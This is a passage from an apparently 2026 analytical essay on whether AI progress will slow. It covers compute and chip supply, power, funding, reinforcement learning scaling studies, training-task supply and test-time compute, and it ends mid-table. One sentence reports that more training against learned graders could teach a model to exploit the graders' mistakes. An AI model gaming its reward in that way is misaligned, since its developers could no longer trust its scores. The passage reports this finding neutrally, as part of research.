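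If this explanation is right, the pause could only be temporary, because once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute, scaling it further would substantially increase the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

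Anthropic's Mythos is the main evidence that large pretraining runs have returned. 80,000 Hours attributes its performance to a larger pretraining run, but infers this from the results and cites no confirmation from Anthropic. Better reinforcement learning could also explain why Mythos is ahead of the trend.

Compute figures would help to settle this, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no authoritative public estimate for any closed frontier model released that year. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in July 2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that pretraining Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly four times his figure for GPT-4.5. This is at least plausible. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models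 has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Grok 4's level to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, and half of that could well be reinforcement learning, which would leave about as much for pretraining as Nesov estimates. But his figure is still one person's estimate rather than a measurement.

### The supply of text

Larger models also need more text. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available. But much of this data is of poor quality, and recent models may need more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

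Most leading models are thought to be sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that such a model might do best with 240 training tokens per active parameter, instead of 20. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need about 400 trillion tokens, compared with 115 trillion at the lower ratio. Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text. Repeating text up to about five times seems to do little harm, so the run would need only 80 trillion unique tokens.

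A shortage of text probably won't stop pretraining from growing before 2028, but it may make each further increase in compute less useful. Nesov expects a model in 2028 to have about 4.5 times less data than would be ideal, and one in 2031 about 15 times less. Material written by models, such as the checked solutions Todd describes, could fill part of the gap.

### Chips and the machines that make them

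The supply of compute is still growing fast. Newly sold computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

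Production of AI chips was able to grow much faster than chip production as a whole because AI chips took a growing share of it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, and its most advanced production lines used to make mostly phone processors. Todd estimates that AI now takes about half of the capacity of those lines, so its share can double once more before growth depends on new factories.

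AI chip production may have less room left to grow by taking advanced manufacturing capacity from other products. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, at just under 60% in 2026 and projects 86% in 2027. Taking all of N3 would increase AI's share by a factor of about 1.7 from the 2026 level, but by less than 1.2 from the level projected for 2027.

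By contrast, Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic production, which would leave room for an eightfold increase. That figure is for a different year and probably covers more than one process. But older processes make less efficient chips, so the N3 figures are likely the better guide to the next two years. Epoch AI also found that the same designers already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Production of both therefore has to expand for AI chip production to grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, memory, packaging and advanced logic have all been in short supply since 2023.

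New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. He describes this as a possibility, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue would give ASML and the chipmaker TSMC strong reasons to do better.

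### Power and construction

Electricity is a less strict limit. At current sales, Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A tenfold increase by 2030 would bring that to 40%, which would require an enormous number of new power plants. But electricity is only a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Permits, skilled labour and construction time are therefore more likely than the price of electricity to hold them back.

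Longer projects could slow the growth of compute in another way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates how long a developer has to wait between planning a project and using the compute:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
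| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows what it will earn. They would rather finance perhaps a tenfold expansion, see whether people buy the resulting products, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last, so they wait longer for this evidence. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, though it also uses a figure of eight months in the same article. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time. At its recent growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, this would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would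 delay that to around 2035.

A year later, the slowdown isn't visible in OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending. This is only mild evidence against the argument, since companies usually decide to build a data centre one to three years before it opens, and those opening in 2026 are no exception. xAI's Colossus is a better counterexample, because the company built it in 122 days and such projects normally take a year or two. Governments could also speed up construction, and companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. It would be much harder to similarly shorten the four or five years it takes to build a chip factory.

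Training for longer has been another source of growth, and it is running out too. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year.

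### Money

Large technology companies have paid for most of the expansion out of their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would have to cover the difference by borrowing, using their savings or raising money from investors.

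Nesov estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that a leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–35 billion in 2026. At the same pace, one would cost about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending levelled off, training compute would grow only as computing got cheaper, which he estimates would add about 2.2-fold every two years. That is about 1.5-fold a year, close to the 1.56-fold that Todd gets from lithography, though their reasons differ.

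Todd is more optimistic about money. Frontier AI companies already take in more than $100 billion a year, and he thinks they could take in trillions within one to three years if current trends continue. That revenue could pay for the next hundredfold increase over 2028 levels. Funding therefore depends on how useful the next models are, and an early disappointment could slow investment well before the factories reach their limits.

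Nesov's later projections also show a gentler slowdown than his first calculation. He expects compute for the largest pretraining run to grow about 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, or 3.9-fold a year, and then 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, or 2.2-fold a year.

### How much a slowdown would delay progress

To see how slower growth in compute would affect the pace of AI progress, suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years. If compute growth then falls to 1.56-fold a year, how long will the next 81-fold increase take?

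If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by 1.56 × 3 = 4.68 a year. The time needed is ln 81 / ln 4.68, or about 2.8 years. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it falls to 1.56-fold as well. Effective compute then grows only 2.43-fold a year, and the same progress takes ln 81 / ln 2.43, or about 4.9 years. The table adds the milder slowdown in Nesov's projections:

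| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Time for two years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 2 years |
| 2.2× | 3× | 6.6× | 2.3 years |
| 2.2× | 2.2× | 4.8× | 2.8 years |
| 1.56× | 3× | 4.7× | 2.8 years |
| 1.56× | 1.56× | 2.4× | 4.9 years |

The calculation assumes that every equal multiplication of effective compute brings equal progress, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, even the worst case in the table is a slowdown to about two-fifths of the old pace, not a halt. (Turning the delay into a date for AGI takes a model of how much progress is still needed.)

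The difference between 2.8 and 4.9 years depends on whether better algorithms need more compute. Researchers find improvements by running experiments, and Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to lead to fewer or smaller improvements. Some improvements also show their full value only at large scale, as with the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grew with compute. However, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance AI systems could rapidly improve AI algorithms despite a lack of compute. It is, by its own description, a rough research note, and it concerns a time when AI does the research. For human researchers with fewer chips than they expected, an outcome between the two cases seems more likely than either one.

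The leading developers may not feel a slowdown in compute supply immediately, because they can take a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they could eventually take all of it, their compute would grow three- to fivefold beyond the growth in supply. At a threefold annual rate, that equals a year to a year and a half of growth. The actual delay would be shorter, because Google, Meta and the Chinese developers also want chips, and the three companies will use much of their own compute to serve customers.

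## Whether more reinforcement learning keeps producing new ability

By late 2026 the leading developers were using more than half of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so the value of extra chips depends largely on what this training does to a model. Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from a few points on OpenAI's charts. Other researchers have measured them in controlled experiments on smaller, openly available models. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable, and similar experiments bear on that question.

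### One training step

DeepSeek trained its R1 models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details. Take the restaurant bill of $84 with a 12.5% tip, which comes to $31.50 for each of three friends. A small training step with four attempts goes like this:

1. The model writes four separate solutions. They end in $31.50, $28.00 (no tip), $94.50 (not divided by three) and $10.50 (only the tip).
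2. A program compares them with the correct answer and gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score, 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for the correct solution and –0.25 for each wrong one.
4. It divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, to get 1.73 and –0.58. These are the solutions' advantages.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that every token of the correct solution becomes a little more probable and every token of the wrong ones a little less, in proportion to the advantages.

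As a formula,

advantage = (score – group mean) / group standard deviation.

DeepSeek used the group's average score, so it didn't need the extra network that an older method trains to predict scores. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of a solution, and the other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

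Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training also makes a pointless detour in a correct solution more probable. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

| Correct solutions out of four | Group mean | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.73 | –0.58 |
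| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | –1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | –1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push. But if all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has used compute to write the solutions and learns nothing about the task from them. (Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs on an Nvidia model that only subtract the mean.)

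DeepSeek used larger groups of solutions to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 built from the base model without any worked examples of reasoning. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 solutions each, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a simple format.

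With groups of 16, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always produces a mixture of right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1 in 10, 81% of groups are mixed. At 1 in 100 the figure is 15%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 1.6%. Problems that the model almost always solves are just as wasteful. More attempts help on hard problems, since 64 attempts at a 1-in-100 problem include a success 47% of the time, but they take four times as much compute. *CoScale-RL* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to collect more worked solutions to the problems that a model can't solve, train the model to imitate them, and apply reinforcement learning once it sometimes succeeds. This depends on having another source of solutions, which may not exist for problems at the limit of what anyone can solve.

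### Curves that level off

The largest open study of how reinforcement learning scales comes mainly from researchers at Meta. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

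success rate = R₀ + (A – R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B measures how steeply the curve rises. The table shows what share of the total gain the model has made at different points.

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the gain if B = 1 | Share of the gain if B = 2 |
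|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 9% | 1% |
| one third | 25% | 10% |
| equal | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% | 90% |
| 10 times | 91% | 99% |

In one comparison, the best recipe had a steepness exponent B of about 2, which means that most of the gain comes within a single order of magnitude of compute. OpenAI's AIME scores kept rising over four orders of magnitude of compute from o1 to o3, so its curve was much shallower, or its problems and methods changed along the way, or both.

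To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and predicted the next 50,000. The actual scores stayed close to the prediction. A run on a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also followed its predicted curve up to nearly three times the compute used for the fit. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that agreed to within about ±2 percentage points.

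The ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model. In an early comparison, doing the final layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so a developer who compares only the final scores of short runs can pick the worse method.

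### A straight line fits as well

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, described a similar process with a formula that has no such ceiling. They trained 63 models based on the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The error rate L, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, fell as a power law in compute:

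log L = E – k × log C.

Here k measures how efficiently a model learns, and E sets the starting level. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage of size shrank above 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one for the same total compute, because each of its training steps used less compute. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the efficiency of the largest one well, and the same kind of formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

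If the power law held forever, the error rate would keep falling towards zero. Khatri's formula, with a ceiling of 61%, implies that it stops at 39%. Both formulas fit their own data closely, so a good fit doesn't seem enough to show which is right at much higher compute.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis and a curve with a ceiling to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both fitted those steps almost perfectly. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The results of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* explains that a run that stops long before the plateau contains too little information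 to show where the plateau is.

Reinforcement learning may not scale predictably in every environment. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind, without a language model. They compared the agents' results on identical copies of a game and used these to give each agent an Elo score, as in chess. Ten times more compute added about 240 Elo points in one game and 220 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the better-trained agent would do better in roughly four comparisons out of five. The trend held for up to 100 times more compute, but only with Elo scores, because the games' own points didn't follow a smooth enough curve. In one of the games, the best model size also shrank for a while as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

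### What a ceiling means for frontier models

Khatri's formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A ceiling of 61% means that this 8-billion-parameter model, trained in this way on these problems, would probably never do much better than 61% on similar ones. Frontier developers can switch to a better base model, add harder problems or allow longer solutions, any of which can raise the ceiling. The 61% therefore isn't an estimate of the limit of reinforcement learning as a whole.

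The curves suggest that running the same training for longer will not keep improving a model much. Once a model is near its ceiling, even a hundredfold increase in compute adds little. To keep improving it, the developer has to keep finding changes that raise the ceiling, and nobody has a scaling law for how often developers will find them.

Better pretraining seems to be one dependable way to get more from reinforcement learning. The chess study trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. So a rate of improvement measured on one base model, such as the slope Ord read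 from OpenAI's charts, may be too low for a later, better model.

Evidence from frontier models is thin. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta's April 2026 announcement of its Muse Spark model shows training scores rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, which suggests Meta hadn't reached a plateau. But scores on training tasks are weaker evidence than scores on new ones, and a chart plotted against steps doesn't show the gain per FLOP, which is what Ord's argument is about. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a higher benchmark score may reflect a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the old one, or only a change in what the benchmark measures.

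### Many attempts by the base model

A model that solves twice as many problems after training may have learned to solve new ones. It may also have been able to solve them all along, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p, its expected pass@k is

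1 – (1 – p)^k.

In a made-up example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful because users don't have to read 64 answers to find the right one, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

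Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

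*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already have written them. Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results. By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger R1, by training on its solutions, did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. The paper concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find solutions more efficiently, but that the base model limits what they can solve.

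One weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random picks would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue's team checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six AIME problems with a clear verdict. Programming is better evidence because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. The base models caught up in programming too.

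The best-known reply, *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued for longer training on a wider range of tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, using several techniques to keep it stable and its answers varied. The model found kinds of solution that its base model had not produced. Yue's team had left open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond its base, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

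### What the 2026 experiments found

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of training varied with the task and the training problems. They trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts on each test. Most often, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue's team had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the effect of training at high numbers of attempts.

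They then compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question by each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, for example, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

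This doesn't prove that the strategies were new. If the base model used one in 1% of its solutions, a sample of 16 solutions would miss it 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can help a model solve more problems, even at 1,024 attempts, simply by making rare strategies more common. Training can also make the model solve fewer problems if it suppresses a strategy that some of them need.

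*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. For the larger models, these effects roughly cancelled out with 16 attempts per puzzle, and the score barely changed.

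The 2026 results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though solving more problems doesn't prove that the model has learned a new kind of reasoning. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how rarely a model must show an ability for that ability to count as absent.

For a forecast of AGI, the distinction between learning new skills and using old ones more reliably may matter less than the length of the tasks. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% per step helps a great deal over 20 steps, and over 200 it raises the chance of success from about one in 1.4 billion to 13%, if the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task. The base model could already do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have completed the task. More reliable use of old skills can therefore produce what is, for any user, a new ability.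 Yue's team tested mostly short problems with a single answer, and named longer interaction with an environment as a possible way past the base model's limits.

That argument works only if the base model sometimes takes each necessary step. Otherwise the developer needs a better base model, a stronger teacher, or a series of easier tasks that lead up to the harder one.

### The supply of tasks

Reinforcement learning requires tasks, and for agents it also requires training environments. An environment contains the task, the software the model can use, and a program that checks the result. For example, a coding environment might contain a software project with a bug to fix, a command line, and a set of tests.

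R1-Zero trained on about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, in 1.6 passes through the data, so the data contained about 208,000 different questions. Developers can reuse tasks much more than that. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found no significant drop in performance when a model trained on each mathematics problem up to 25 times. At 100 times, the model began to overfit, improving on the training problems at the expense of new ones.

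As a rough calculation, suppose a frontier developer uses 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP for reinforcement learning, half of the largest run that recent growth would imply for 2026. That is about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1. If each attempt used as much compute as one of R1-Zero's and the developer used every task 25 times, it would need about 27 million different tasks. But frontier models are larger and work on longer tasks, so each attempt takes more compute. If an attempt took 100 times as much, 270,000 tasks would be enough, although longer tasks are harder to build and check.

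Even a large stock of training problems can run out of useful ones as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the performance ceiling in their comparison. Developers who do this need a steady supply of harder problems. They also need them in many fields, because Tan's team found that training on mathematics brought only slight gains in programming and science and made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

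Different tasks also need different training settings. The five Nemotron runs used expert-built tasks in software engineering, following constraints, using tools, reading charts and working with documents. The tool-use run, for example, penalized long reasoning. The penalty started after 6,144 tokens in a turn and grew to 0.1 over the next 10,240, so it could reduce a correct solution's advantage from 0.75 to 0.65.

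Where no program can check the work, developers can have a model grade it, but that limits how long they can train. DeepSeek used learned graders for helpfulness and safety in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It found that more steps with these graders could teach the model to exploit their mistakes.

When researchers discuss the cost, they mostly talk about labour, such as the experts and the copied office software that Patel described. Their opinions in 2026 about the effect of more reinforcement learning differed less than one might expect. In September Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge said models might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or an environment, but still fail when real work differs from the imitation.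 He considered this unlikely. John Schulman agreed that this was the main technical risk, and added that models might remain too poor at checking their own work. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, said the answer depended on how far the current recipe, including ever more environments, falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip.

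## How far longer thinking goes, and what it costs

Test-time compute can go into longer reasoning, repeated attempts or many agents, and these methods have different limits. Take a wedding with 80 guests and a long list of requests about who should sit with whom:

- With longer reasoning, one model drafts a seating plan, notices that it has put two feuding cousins together, and revises it. The model writes its tokens one after another, so thinking ten times longer takes about ten times as long.
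- With repeated attempts, the model writes 100 plans from scratch, and a program keeps the one that breaks the fewest requests. The attempts can run at the same time, but none of them benefits from what another has discovered.
- With many agents, several copies of the model divide up the tables and send each other messages. This is also fast, but the agents spend tokens on the messages and may duplicate each other's work.

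### A hundred attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 – (1 – p)^k, known as pass@k. For a model with a 1% chance per attempt, this is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A user who picks one of the 100 answers at random still has a 1% chance of getting a correct one. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if the model makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, because more attempts make it more certain that this mistake will be the most common answer.

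Even an accurate checking program can set a low limit. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and the user takes one of the accepted answers at random:

| Wrong answers that the program accepts | Chance of a correct result with 100 attempts | With unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

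Only about one in 100 of the model's answers here is correct. If the program that checks them wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

*Test-Time Compute Scaling*, an overview of the field, summarises two early results from 2024. In one, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by four orders of magnitude, and the share of problems the model solved at least once rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A possible explanation is that problems vary widely in difficulty. A model will usually need tens of attempts for a problem it solves one time in ten, and thousands for a problem it solves one time in a thousand. If a test has about as many problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another batch.

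Snell and colleagues studied two ways to use test-time compute better. In one, a second model guides a search by scoring individual reasoning steps. In the other, the model adapts its answers to the question. When they chose the method based on the problem's difficulty, a model could match or beat one 14 times its size.

### Larger budgets in 2026

By 2026 token budgets had become much larger. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading models on seven benchmarks with different token limits. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the limit increased from one million to ten million tokens. On mathematics and academic questions, they rose by about 22% as the limit increased to five million. About 8% of the cybersecurity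 tasks needed more than ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million, so an evaluator who stops an agent earlier will underestimate what it can do.

Extra tokens helped most when the agents could check their own work, for instance by running a program. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. We would expect this from the table above, since an agent that can't tell a better answer from a worse one gains little from more attempts.

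AISI also compared agents' token use with the time a human expert needs, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. If these figures are taken at face value, going from an hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the human's time by 40 and the agent's tokens by about 1,000, so the agent uses about 25 times as many tokens per hour of human work. The figures are rough orders of magnitude, so the true factor could be much smaller or larger.

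That factor matters because an agent's cost can rise for two reasons, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains. The agent may be doing a larger task, which would also have cost more with a human, or it may cost more relative to a human doing the same task. Only the second kind of increase eventually makes the agent too expensive to be useful.

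Longer thinking can replace some training, but at a poor rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute at test time. That is about 25 times more thinking for ten times less training, and about 630 times more for a hundred times less. The 630 figure is close to the 1,000 that Ord used to compare reinforcement learning with a GPT generation, and far below the 100,000 in the passage that Todd quotes.

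MIRI also finds that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any test-time budget. Larger models gained more per token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones. METR (2026) similarly observes that new models typically make the most difference when an evaluator spends a lot. They can reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price, so an old model with an enormous budget is a poor substitute for a new one.

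### Gains beyond the training range

Tillman, of the research organisation Forethought, proposes an explanation for why performance levels off in some models and not in others. During reinforcement learning, a model has limited compute for each task. If it never writes more than 100,000 tokens per task in training, some models would stop improving at about that length when people use them, while others would keep improving well past it. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

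Tillman defines the limit, N, so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that each use at most N. He uses this instead of the maximum because a single enormous task could raise the maximum, even though a model can't learn much from one task. He then describes the gains beyond N with two numbers.

The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it uses 20 times N and then levels off, its ceiling is 20. Tillman believes some methods may have ceilings of 1,000 to 1,000,000, or none.

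The slope measures how much of the earlier trend survives beyond N. Take the curve f that fits the model's scores up to N, and extend it to a larger amount of compute C. The slope is the number p for which

actual score at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) – f(N)).

For example, suppose a model scores 60% at N and its earlier trend predicts 70% at ten times N. If it scores 65% instead, it has made half of the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. A slope of 0 means extra compute doesn't raise the score, and a slope of 1 means the old trend continues. Tillman expects the slope to fall as a model goes further beyond its training range.

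He thinks there is pretty good evidence that the first reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, gained nothing beyond their training range. In November 2026 he wrote that developers had begun to master extrapolation only in the previous year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in fields where it can't.

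The AISI results fit this timing. The newest models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and their cybersecurity scores were still higher at budgets above 100 million tokens. But developers may have trained the newer models on longer tasks, so these results don't show that the gains come from extrapolation. A model that improves up to 100 million tokens has a ceiling of 1,000 times N if N was 100,000 tokens, but shows no extrapolation if N was 100 million. Tillman acknowledges that outsiders mostly can't tell which is the case, since developers don't publish how much compute they use per training task.

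The two explanations have different consequences for a forecast. If a model stops at N, a developer has to pay for longer training tasks before users can benefit from longer thinking. If the ceiling is high, the developer can train on cheap short tasks and still solve much longer ones by paying for more thinking. Tillman expects this to speed up the most impressive capabilities in particular.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

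More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) first tested models on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where they stayed accurate as their reasoning got longer. Accuracy also declined little on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The researchers then designed five main tasks to find conditions where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. They found such conditions, but because they went looking for them, the results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

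A simple calculation shows how longer thinking can help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose that each time a model reviews its work, it corrects a wrong answer 5% of the time and spoils a right one 2% of the time. Its accuracy then moves towards 5 / (5 + 2), or 71%, wherever it started:

| Accuracy before reviewing | After 10 reviews | After very many reviews |
|---|---|---|
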